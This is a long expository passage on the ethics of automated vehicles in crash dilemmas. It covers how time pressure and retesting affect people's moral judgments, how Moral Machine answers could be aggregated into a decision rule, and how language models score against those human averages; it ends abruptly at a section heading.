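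This objection is convincing where haste only adds noise. Nobody would want a car to hit a pedestrian instead of steering into an empty lane 12% of the time because hurried drivers do. Sütfeld and colleagues use the inconsistency of their hurried drivers to argue for leaving such decisions to algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with their view that a vehicle's ethics should follow human decisions made in the same context. Real drivers often have less than a second to decide, so following their decisions closely would mean copying some of their mistakes. If Sütfeld and colleagues choose the four-second answers instead, they are departing from the real context to get better answers, and it is unclear why they should stop at four seconds.

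The objection that hurried answers don't count because rules are written at leisure also applies to many answers collected without a deadline. In the 2019 study by Sütfeld and colleagues, participants who used an ordinary screen had no time limit, but between 72% and 82% of their answers came within the roughly four seconds that the headset group had. Having more time evidently doesn't ensure that people deliberate. Even the thirty or sixty seconds that Frank and colleagues gave their slower groups allow far less deliberation than a public inquiry. Anyone who raises this objection should want participants to read arguments, discuss them and answer again, which none of these studies asked them to do.

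Quick reactions still matter for some purposes. A company that fears a backlash needs to know how people will react to a headline about a crash, and most readers will not think for three minutes before reacting. Regulators may also want to compare a vehicle with the human driver it replaces, who has no time to think.

Slower answers seem the better guide for setting the rule itself, but being slower doesn't make them right. Given more time, the Danish observers moved from a preference for protecting pedestrians to an almost even split. They may have corrected a crude reaction, or they may have talked themselves out of a sound conviction that people in the car should bear its risks, and we can't tell which from the experiment. Frank and colleagues point out that a manufacturer who wanted more emotional, norm-driven answers could easily get them by limiting people's time. Letting people take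 as long as they liked would suit a manufacturer who wanted to protect its passengers.

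## Whether people give the same answer twice

People may change their answers even when the viewpoint, the default and the time limit stay the same. Researchers can only find out by asking the same person the same question on another day, and almost nobody has done this with vehicle dilemmas.

Asking the same people twice would show how much of the variation in answers comes from people disagreeing with each other and how much from individuals being inconsistent. The pooled choices behind the value-of-life scale could not show this. If 65.5% of drivers would always spare the boy rather than the man and the rest never would, nobody would change their answer in a second test. If instead every driver had a 65.5% chance of sparing the boy each time, about 45% of drivers (2 × 0.655 × 0.345) would change their answer.

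### Three measures of consistency

The test-retest correlation is the correlation between people's answers on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answers do not help predict the second. It would still be 1 if everybody moved one point up a rating scale, and it does not show how many people changed sides.

Response instability is how often one person answers the same question differently on different occasions. The formula here follows Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, who start from the answer that the person gives most often:

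$$\text{response instability} = 1 - \frac{\text{times the person gave their most frequent answer}}{\text{times the person saw the question}}$$

Someone who sees a dilemma ten times and chooses to swerve eight times has a response instability of 0.2. With two possible answers, the maximum is 0.5.

If a person answers against their own leaning with probability *e* each time, the chance that two answers differ is 2*e*(1 − *e*), because exactly one of them must go against the leaning. For *e* = 0.2, that is 32%. Some studies report *e* and others report the chance that two answers differ, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

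Model instability is disagreement between the decision models fitted to one person's answers from different sessions. Researchers fit one model to each session, have both models predict a large set of new choices, and calculate

$$\text{model instability} = 1 - \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where p<sub>obs</sub> is the share of choices on which the two models agree and p<sub>exp</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of choices and chance alone would give 50%, model instability is 0.4. This measure can pick up changes that a few repeated questions miss. For example, a person might still spare the child in the one dilemma that researchers repeat, but have started to give age more weight everywhere else.

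### Six dilemmas, a week apart

For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them in the UK, the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, including the footbridge case, one death would save five people. Participants rated whether the person in the story should act, on a seven-point scale with "neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the stories harder to recognise.

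The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Participants changed 49% of their ratings, by about two points on average. Around half of these changes affected only how strongly participants favoured or opposed the act, but 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, as participants switched from favouring the act to opposing it or the reverse. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The ratings that crossed the midpoint moved 3.6 points on average, so most of these participants had not just wavered around the middle of the scale.

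Of the participants, 46% never reversed a judgment, 33% reversed one, and 21% reversed two or more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, we would expect about 40%, 40% and 20%. The actual figures are close to that, which suggests that most people are slightly inconsistent, rather than a few being very inconsistent.

People do not seem to be unusually inconsistent about runaway trolleys, even though the cases are artificial. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that the correlation between people's first and second answers was similar to those reported for other moral questionnaires. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, also found judgments about dilemmas roughly as stable as answers to two questionnaires about general moral views.

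Some participants might have changed their answers because they had thought about the dilemmas and found a good reason to. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants to judge the dilemmas a third time after another week, and 241 gave usable answers. People who had found a good reason should mostly have kept their new view. Instead, the odds of reversing between the second and third sessions were 4.9 times as high if the participant had also reversed between the first and second.

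We can compare this ratio with what random error would produce. Suppose participants never change their leanings but sometimes answer against them. If someone's first two answers differ, either one is equally likely to be the error, so the third answer will differ from the second half the time. With an overall reversal rate of 14%, the odds ratio would be about 11. If instead all changes lasted, and everyone was equally likely to make a new one, the ratio would be 1. The actual ratio lies between the two, so some of the changes may have been lasting. We can't tell how many, because the researchers' model also adjusts for differences between participants and between dilemmas, which could lower the ratio too.

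The evidence suggests that most changes in participants' answers did not come from reflection. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. They accounted for 16% to 19% of the changes, hardly more than their share of the sample. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted who would change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge, however, that people often misjudge why they changed an answer.

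### Choosing who gets a kidney

Participants in that study judged whether to act, whereas vehicle surveys usually ask people to choose between two possible victims. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran longer retests on a life-and-death choice of this second kind, in which two patients need a kidney and only one is available. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two experiments with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants chose between the patients in 60 pairs, who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

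When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals hardly ever changed their answers. For the controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues put average response instability at around 10–18%, although the averages they list for individual pairs are only 10% to 14%. Individuals varied widely. On one pair, 20 participants never changed their answer, while four chose each option almost equally often.

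Careless clicking does not explain much of this. In the second experiment, participants saw a window where they could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so haste is an unlikely explanation too.

Close calls are a better explanation for why people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues gave each patient a score based on the participant's other choices, using the same kind of logit model as the value-of-life scale. On the controversial pairs, answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer together (the gap and stability had a correlation of 0.43). This makes a person's values harder to learn, because close calls are also the most informative about how that person trades one feature against another.

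Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with many more people. They recruited 1,410 participants for up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair of patients, and was higher when the two patients had more differences that favoured opposite choices. People who return several times and pass every attention check are presumably more careful than most, so the general public may be less consistent.

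Participants in both studies saw each repeated pair twice per session, except in the first of the two smaller experiments, where they saw it once. Response instability therefore combines changes in their answers within about 20 minutes with changes over several days.

### How much did the decision models change?

Models fitted to people's answers appear much less stable than the answers themselves. In the experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to two sessions from the same person predicted the same choice for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the roughly 74% for models fitted to different people.

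However, much of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to so few answers. The researchers also generated answers from an imaginary participant who always followed the same list of rules. Models fitted to separate sessions of these answers still agreed on only 88% of pairs, so about 12 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement could arise even if a person's values never changed. The models used to compare strangers also had far more data, because they were fitted to all of each person's sessions. The six-point gap therefore probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers.

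Keswani and colleagues found that a participant's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). To find out whether instability makes people harder to predict, they divided participants at the median on both kinds of stability, then trained AI models on some of the choices and tested them on others. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was smallest for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, which predicted all groups less accurately than the models trained on individuals did.

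Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If a woman answers against her own leaning 15% of the time, a model that correctly identifies her leaning will still get 15% of her answers wrong. But in three of the four tests, predictions for the people who were unstable on both measures also got worse as the number of questions since training increased. A constant rate of random error would not produce that, so some participants probably did change how they decided as the questions went on.

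### Would vehicle dilemmas be different?

No published study seems to have asked the same people the same vehicle dilemmas on different days. Frank and colleagues had people judge six classic dilemmas, including the trolley and footbridge cases, about a week before the Danish laboratory study, but the laboratory dilemmas were different. *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models* describes an experiment in which each participant answered three vehicle dilemmas in a row. Some had at most seven seconds per answer, and others had to wait at least a minute before answering. That design can show whether answers change during a session, but not whether they would be the same a week later.

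The kidney studies are the closest substitute. As in the Moral Machine, participants choose which of two people to save based on a few listed features. But each kidney patient is described by up to eight features, several of them numbers, whereas most Moral Machine players can take in a picture of a boy and a pensioner at a glance. Boerstler and colleagues warn that results for automated vehicles might be very different.

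If people change their answers mainly on close choices, they should almost never do so when a car must hit either a child or a dog, and should do so more often when the choice is between two children crossing illegally and three adults crossing on green. This prediction is reasonable, but nobody has yet run the retest needed to check it.

The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, and there is more direct evidence about this type of survey. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight well-known political science studies. Respondents who saw an identical pair of options again moments later made the same choice only about 75% of the time, so answers can vary considerably even when almost no time has passed.

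The next table gives both percentages for each study so that the studies can be compared. Each study reports only one, and the other follows from 2*e*(1 − *e*) if everyone is equally unstable. If a few people account for most of the instability, the two percentages will be closer together than the formula implies.

| Study | What people answered again | Answers against a person's usual choice | Chance that two answers differ |
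|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Sacrificial dilemmas, a week apart | 7.6% | 14% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Controversial kidney pairs, up to ten sessions | 10–18% | 18–30% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney pairs, three to five sessions | 6–20% | 11–32% |
| Clayton and colleagues | Political conjoint tasks, moments apart | 14.6% | 25% |

Inconsistent answers also distort the AMCE. Clayton and colleagues assume that a person gives the opposite of their true preference with probability τ. If τ is the same in every scenario, the errors multiply the AMCE by 1 − 2τ. With τ at 14.6%, that factor is 0.71.

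If Moral Machine players were as inconsistent as these respondents, the true effect of age would be 0.49 / 0.71, or about 0.69, and without errors players would have spared the young in about 85% of pairs instead of 74.5%. Nobody knows how inconsistent the players were, so this only illustrates how much errors could matter. Clayton and colleagues also warn that correcting for errors sometimes weakens an effect or reverses its sign, which can happen if people make more errors in some scenarios than in others.

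### When individuals change but the majority does not

A survey's totals can be stable even when many individuals are not. Suppose that 600 people out of 1,000 lean towards having a car swerve, the other 400 lean towards having it stay on course, and everyone answers against their own leaning 7.6% of the time. The expected share of answers in favour of swerving is

$$0.6 \times 0.924 + 0.4 \times 0.076 = 58.5\%.$$

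If researchers ask again a week later, 14% of people (2 × 0.076 × 0.924) will give a different answer, which is the reversal rate Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. But about 70 people will switch in each direction, so the expected majority is still 58.5%. The errors make the majority look slightly smaller than it is, by the same amount both times.

Unstable answers are therefore a bigger problem for a car that follows its owner's personal settings than for a survey of what most people want. If owners reversed their judgments as often as these participants did, about one in seven would choose a different setting a week later.

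Boerstler and colleagues are more cautious about totals. For one pair of patients, participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, and average response instability was nearly 14%. The researchers conclude that it is hard to be certain that participants preferred A. They are right, given that there were only 52 participants, but instability alone does not necessarily cast doubt on the majority. If people on both sides made errors equally often, the true majority for A would be slightly larger, about 54%.

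Surveys can report the wrong majority if one side holds its view less firmly than the other. Suppose that 52% of people lean towards staying on course but answer against that leaning 15% of the time, while the 48% who lean towards swerving do so only 5% of the time. The expected share for swerving is then 0.48 × 0.95 + 0.52 × 0.15, or 53.4%. Repeated surveys would tend to show a majority for swerving, although most people lean the other way. Researchers could discover this only by asking the same individuals more than once.

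A group's average answer can also shift between sessions, which random errors that cancel out can't explain. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, participants judged trolley- and footbridge-type dilemmas in two sessions, and on average they rated the utilitarian option as less morally acceptable in the second.

### Changes of mind and lapses of attention

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system meant to follow people's values should take account of some changes in their answers and ignore others. A man's later answers are the better guide if he has decided after reflection that a pedestrian's age should not matter, but his earlier answers are better if he has since become tired and stopped reading the descriptions. His choices may look the same in both cases.

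Suppose a car must hit either a jaywalker or someone crossing lawfully, and two respondents see this dilemma in each of five sessions. The first spares the jaywalker twice and then the lawful pedestrian three times. The second goes back and forth, but also spares the lawful pedestrian three times. Both have a response instability of 0.4, because the formula doesn't depend on the order of the answers. The order suggests that the first respondent changed their mind and the second was undecided, but the first might equally have grown bored by the third session and started looking only at the crossing signal.

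Something similar happened in the kidney study, where participants with the most stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been saving effort because they were tired. Their choices also fit the possibility that they were working out what they cared about, since people sometimes start with a complicated way of deciding and simplify it with practice.

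People's answers to related questions may shift together even when they have not reconsidered their views, so this pattern is not enough to distinguish reflection from random error. In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) had 80 psychology students answer a questionnaire about moral values six times within about 25 minutes, and analysed the answers of 66. The students' answers changed even though they received no new information. Answers about harm and fairness tended to shift together, as did answers about loyalty, authority and purity.

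People's answers can also change when their views have not. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose a different one each time. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender could likewise give different answers if forced to choose between a man and a woman, so a retest of vehicle dilemmas should include the option of treating them equally.

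The right way to combine answers from different sessions depends on why the answers changed. Giving recent answers more weight makes sense if people are learning what they think, but it makes the result worse if they are getting tired. Averaging all the sessions reduces random error, but if someone has changed their mind, it mixes their old view with their new one.

Researchers could ask people for their reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation, and four changed their opinion about whether some feature mattered while they were explaining it. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not count, but began to treat those hours as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. A record of choices alone might have shown that work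 hours had become more important to this participant, but not why.

Some interviewees also wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their decision. People who fill such gaps with different assumptions on different days may change their answers without changing their values. A vehicle survey that doesn't say why a pedestrian is crossing on red leaves a similar gap.

Explaining a choice to an interviewer may lead people to change an answer they would otherwise have kept. People also describe their own decisions imperfectly. In the larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, participants with the most stable answers tended to report that more features mattered to them than their choices suggested.

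An experiment could avoid relying on self-reports. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving people arguments against their judgments between sessions. If researchers gave the arguments to a random half of the participants, any additional lasting changes in that half would be due to the arguments. They could study fatigue in the same way by randomly varying session length. These experiments would show how much arguments and fatigue change answers on average, but not why a particular person changed a particular answer.

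## Combining many people's answers into one rule

Even if each person's answers stayed the same from day to day, they would not be enough to decide what a car should do. The Moral Machine can generate about 26 million dilemmas, and real crashes also vary in speed, distance and degree of injury, so nearly every crash will be one that nobody has judged. People who have judged similar cases will have disagreed about them. To use their answers, a manufacturer would have to predict what each person would say about the new case, then settle the disagreement by aggregation, which means combining many people's answers into one ranking or decision rule. Different aggregation methods can produce different decisions from the same answers.

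### A vote among models of voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a complete system of this kind from 18,254,285 Moral Machine answers given by 1,303,778 people. They described each possible outcome with 23 numbers, which record how many characters of each type it involves, their total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

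They then fitted a separate model to each voter. The model gives the voter one weight per feature, written together as β, and scores an outcome by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

$$P(x \succ z)=\Phi\big(\beta\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This works much like the logit model behind the value-of-life scale. A gap of 0 between the two scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84%, and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

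A car with failed brakes has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the researchers combined them in advance by averaging the weights of all N voters:

$$\bar\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

In a new dilemma, the car scores each available outcome with the averaged weights, and a voting rule picks the winner. Different voting rules often pick different winners, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters here. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, will rank the option with the highest average score first or tied for first. The vote therefore adds little, because averaging the weights has already settled the disagreements between voters.

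The researchers intended the system as a last resort, for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not specify what it should do.

### What 98% accuracy meant

The averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of dilemmas with ten, which is what its reported accuracy measures. For each vote, the researchers drew voters at random, used each one's fitted model to rank the options, and found the winner by Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Averaging the models therefore seldom gives a different result from holding a vote. The accuracy does not measure how well the models predicted people's answers, so it could have been just as high if the models had misrepresented the voters.

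The models fitted to individual voters may well be inaccurate, because each voter gave only about 14 answers, too few to determine 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much data the fitting step needs by using simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With ten features, the fitted models produced the right collective winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, they did so only 74.6% of the time after 30 answers. The researchers expect much of the noise in real voters' models to cancel out when the models are combined. That is plausible for random errors, but not for errors that many voters share, such as misreading the same picture.

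A later application involved fewer people but collected more answers from each. Some of the researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, on a system for deciding which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of their preferences predicted individual answers with about 90% accuracy. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) also names kidney exchanges and judicial deliberation as possible uses for this approach.

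Researchers can also learn more from each answer by choosing the next question based on earlier answers. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tried this with 193 people who compared policies for allocating hospital beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Questions chosen this way outperformed random ones by 21% at identifying policies that respondents preferred. The Moral Machine used randomly chosen questions, which work well for estimating average effects but are a slow way to learn about one person.

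### Borrowing strength from a group

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a way to learn more from a single 13-dilemma session. They first replaced the separate character types with shared features such as "old" and "female", so that a player's choice about an elderly man also provides information about how that player values an elderly woman. They then assumed that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country, cluster around a group norm:

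$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g,\ \Sigma^g)$$

w<sub>i</sub> stands for one person's weights and w<sup>g</sup> for the group's average weights. Σ<sup>g</sup> describes how much members' weights differ and which weights tend to vary together. For example, people who value babies highly probably also value pregnant women highly, so an answer about one improves the estimate for the other.

A simplified example with a single weight shows how an individual borrows strength from the group. Suppose the group's average weight on youth is 1, and members' true weights vary around it with a variance of 0.25. One man's few answers suggest a weight of 3, with an error variance of 0.75. The best estimate then gives his own answers a share of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or one quarter:

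$$1 + 0.25\times(3-1) = 1.5.$$

As he answers more questions, the error variance falls and the estimate moves towards what his own answers suggest.

Kim and colleagues trained the model on the first eight answers from each of up to 128 players and predicted each player's other five. Accuracy rose as they added players. It did not rise for a version that treated every player as unrelated to the others, because that version could not use one player's answers to predict another's. The full model also predicted better than versions that gave everyone the same weights.

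However, the model makes people with unusual views look more typical of their group than they are. This should have little effect on the group's average, but it could change the result of a vote. If a tenth of a group would spare the elderly over the young, and each of them has answered only eight questions, the model may predict that most of them would side with the majority. Kim and colleagues do not propose a way to combine the individual models into one decision.

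### When averaging and voting disagree

Suppose a car must hit either a child crossing on red or two adults crossing on green. The voters fall into three groups, and the invented weights below show how much each group values sparing a child, saving one additional life, and sparing people who cross lawfully.

| Group | Share of voters | Child | Additional life | Lawful crossing | Whom the group would spare |
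|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth first | 40% | 5 | 1 | 1 | The child, by 3 |
| Numbers first | 35% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | The adults, by 1 |
| Law first | 25% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | The adults, by 1 |
| Average of all voters | 100% | 2.6 | 1.05 | 0.95 | The child, by 0.6 |

The adults win a majority vote by 60% to 40%, but the child wins under averaging because the youth-first group has a stronger preference than the other two groups.

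A large weight in a fitted model may only mean that someone answers consistently, so the argument that averaging rightly gives strong preferences more influence may not hold. A woman who cares deeply about both children and the law, and finds this choice agonising, could end up with smaller weights than a man who applies one simple rule every time. The size of the weights is especially unreliable with 14 answers per voter, because whenever some set of weights fits all of a voter's answers, doubling the weights fits them even better.

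A researcher could rescale the weights so that every voter's list has the same length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). In this example, the average would then favour the adults by 0.09, so whom the car hit would depend on the choice of scaling. The 98.2% agreement between averaging and voting suggests that such conflicts were rare in the test dilemmas. They are most likely in close cases, where people would also most want guidance.

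### What averaging does to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how averaging treats a minority in a deliberately simple model. The population consists of two groups, everyone within a group has identical weights, and all lists of weights have the same length. The dilemmas are spread evenly over all possible trade-offs. If φ is the angle between the two groups' weights, in degrees, they disagree on a fraction φ/180 of dilemmas. When the minority makes up a fraction α of the population, it follows from their result that the minority wins this share of the disputed cases:

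$$\frac{1}{\varphi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}\right)$$

The table shows the share for minorities of three sizes.

| Minority's share of the population | Groups disagree on a third of dilemmas | On half | On two-thirds | On five-sixths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% | 21% | 13% |
| 40% | 39% | 37% | 34% | 26% |

When the car uses the mean of each weight, the minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the two groups disagree more. Feffer and colleagues present this as a fairness problem, but averaging protects minorities more than a majority vote on each dilemma or the median of each weight would. In their model, the minority would lose every dispute under either alternative.

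That protection can disappear if people misreport their preferences to influence the result. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that in any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, there is no stable outcome. To manipulate the result this way, people would need to know the size of each group and the current average. Casual players of an online game are unlikely to know these things, but an organised campaign might find out.

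Random dictatorship avoids both problems by drawing one person at random and following that person's weights. On average, a minority then gets its way in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. With automated vehicles, a single draw would impose one person's priorities on the whole fleet, while a new draw for every crash would make cars treat identical crashes differently.

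A rule can also divide decisions over a long series of dilemmas so that each group gets its way in proportion to its size. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests five such rules on Moral Machine data. A single model trained on everyone's pooled answers agreed with approval voting, which lets voters support several options, in 84% of rounds. Both agreed less often with the proportional rules, so using a proportional rule would change what some cars did.

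It is less clear that every minority should get its share. Feffer and colleagues describe their minority as disadvantaged, but their mathematics applies to any minority with a different opinion. If a tenth of people wanted cars to favour the rich, a proportional rule would settle about a tenth of the disputed cases their way.

### One rule or a rule for each country

If each country had its own rule, that rule would follow the country's majority even if most people in the world disagreed. Traffic law already varies by country, and drivers adapt when they cross a border. There is also a statistical reason for separate rules. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* cites earlier work in which grouping respondents by country made predictions from the Moral Machine data more accurate.

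However, most of the disagreement seems to be within countries. Even in the countries with the strongest preference for the young, players spared the older side in about a fifth of pairs. National rules would usually agree in a simple choice between a child and a pensioner, but they would differ on trade-offs such as how many adults outweigh one child.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a more serious objection. If a culture placed less value on members of an ethnic minority, aggregating its preferences would build that prejudice into its vehicles. A worldwide average might dilute the prejudice, though countries with the most players would dominate it. Countries could instead set their own trade-offs, with all cars forbidden from using characteristics such as ethnicity. Someone would then have to decide which characteristics to forbid, and aggregating more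 answers would not settle that.

### Measuring language models against the Moral Machine

Researchers have also used the Moral Machine's averages to score language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In January 2026, Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, reported results for 75 model configurations. Most of them judged 10,000 written dilemmas, and those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for each model, one per Moral Machine feature, and measured how far they were from the human values:

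$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

Here m<sub>k</sub> is the model's AMCE for feature k and h<sub>k</sub> is the human one. Larger models were closer to the human averages, but having ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reduced the distance by only about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times as large. Reasoning at length also brought models closer, especially small ones.

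We can calculate from the published human effects that a model choosing by coin toss in every dilemma would have nine effects of zero and a distance of about 1.1. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compared 52 models and found distances from 0.6, for a version of GPT-4, to 2.0, for two small Gemma models. The median for open-source models was 1.2, so a typical one was no closer to the human averages than a model choosing by coin toss.

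The measure also penalises consistency. A model that always spared humans over pets, the larger group over the smaller, and the young, female, fit and high-status characters over their counterparts would match the majority of human answers on all six features. But its effects would all be 1, while the human effects are between 0.12 and about 0.6, so its distance would be about 1.6, worse than the coin's. To match the human effect for age, a model has to spare the young in 74.5% of pairs and the old in the rest. A small distance therefore shows that a model's overall mix of answers resembles the players' mix, but not that the model would make the choice most people would make in a particular dilemma.

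A single distance also may not show whether a model exaggerates human preferences or reverses them. GPT-4 mostly exaggerated them, saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones almost every time. Claude 3 Opus, at a distance of 1.2, reversed some of them, favouring passengers over pedestrians and large people over fit ones.

The way researchers collected the human numbers also limits their use as a standard. The players were self-selected and had to pick a side, even on gender, fitness and status, which large majorities in Bigman and Gray's studies wanted cars to ignore. A model that ignored those three features and matched the players exactly on the other six would still have a distance of about 0.4 from them. Takemoto acknowledges that most of the players came from Western countries and that their average is not a universal moral standard.

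*Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 13,122 dilemmas, without relying on a single distance measure. The dilemmas cover every combination of the chosen levels of group size, age, gender, risk of death and lawful or unlawful crossing. The models differed markedly in whom they saved. A logit model of GPT-4's choices showed effects of expected deaths, age and gender. Because the risk of death varied from 20% to 80%, this design can show how a model weighs the probability of death against the number of people at risk. The Moral Machine cannot show this because the deaths in its dilemmas are certain.

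### Language models in place of respondents

If a language model could predict people's answers well enough, researchers might use it instead of running a survey. *SimBench* tests this by having 45 models predict how groups of people answered questions in 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine. The best model scored 40.8, on a scale where 0 means no better than assuming every answer was equally popular and 100 means a perfect prediction. Models did better on ordinary opinion surveys than on moral dilemmas, and they were less accurate when simulating a specific group, particularly one defined by religious practice.

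Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them on questions where people are most divided. This is a serious weakness if models are used in place of respondents, because how answers are combined matters most when people are divided.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a simpler test in which people and models rated short moral scenarios before and after a small change in wording. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When "things for themselves" became food for their children, the rating fell to −0.32. The rating from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. A model with this weakness could miss a small change to a crash dilemma that matters a great deal to people, such as which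 pedestrian had the green light.

Newer models may well do better, since *SimBench* scores rise with a model's size and correlate strongly with its general knowledge. But researchers can only check a model's predictions against answers people have given. They would have to assume that the model remains accurate on dilemmas nobody has judged, where a substitute for human answers would be most useful.

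The voter models that Noothigattu and colleagues built also answer on people's behalf, but each one learns from its own voter's choices, whereas a language model can produce an answer for a pedestrian whom nobody has asked. *SimBench* warns that replacing participants with language models could take away marginalised communities' chance to shape decisions that affect them.

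## Whether public answers should decide what vehicles do

Concern about who gets to answer makes sense only if the answers should influence what vehicles do. The case for letting them do so can be set out in four steps:

1. Unavoidable-accident dilemmas matter in practice, so someone has to decide how vehicles should handle them.
2. Researchers can find out how the public wants vehicles to handle them.
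3. What the public wants has some authority.
4. Policy should therefore reflect what the public wants.

Critics have challenged all three premises. The conclusion is also vague, since policymakers could "reflect" public opinion by copying it, by avoiding what most people would refuse to accept, or by explaining why the vehicle does something else.

### Do the dilemmas matter in practice?

In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported that David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, considers the trolley problem a myth. On this view, an automated car should in theory never get into a situation where it can't prevent the accident.

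Taken literally, this can't be right for a car that drives at normal speeds. A car that brakes at 8 m/s², starting a fifth of a second after it detects a child, needs about 15 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 6 metres from 30 km/h. If the child runs out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead, the faster car will hit the child however good its software is. The car could avoid this by slowing down beside every parked van, but that would delay its passengers and the drivers behind.

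Twohig's objection is stronger if it is about dilemmas rather than accidents in general. When the car meets the child, braking is the best it can do, so there is no choice to make. A dilemma also requires a second potential victim, enough grip and time to steer, and sensors that can identify what lies in each direction. These conditions will rarely occur together.

Nobody knows how rarely automated vehicles face dilemmas in which every option causes harm. Waymo's cars have driven at least 200 million miles autonomously, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Even if they met no dilemma in that distance, the true rate could be as high as one per 67 million miles, at 95% confidence. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so a fully automated national fleet could then face up to 45,000 dilemmas a year. The real number may be tiny, but 200 million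 miles without a dilemma would not be enough to show that.

The better reply to the engineers is that vehicles also distribute risk in ordinary driving. A European Commission expert group took this approach in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), treating dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. On this view, the first premise holds for many more decisions than those in crashes with failed brakes.

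### How a planner distributes risk

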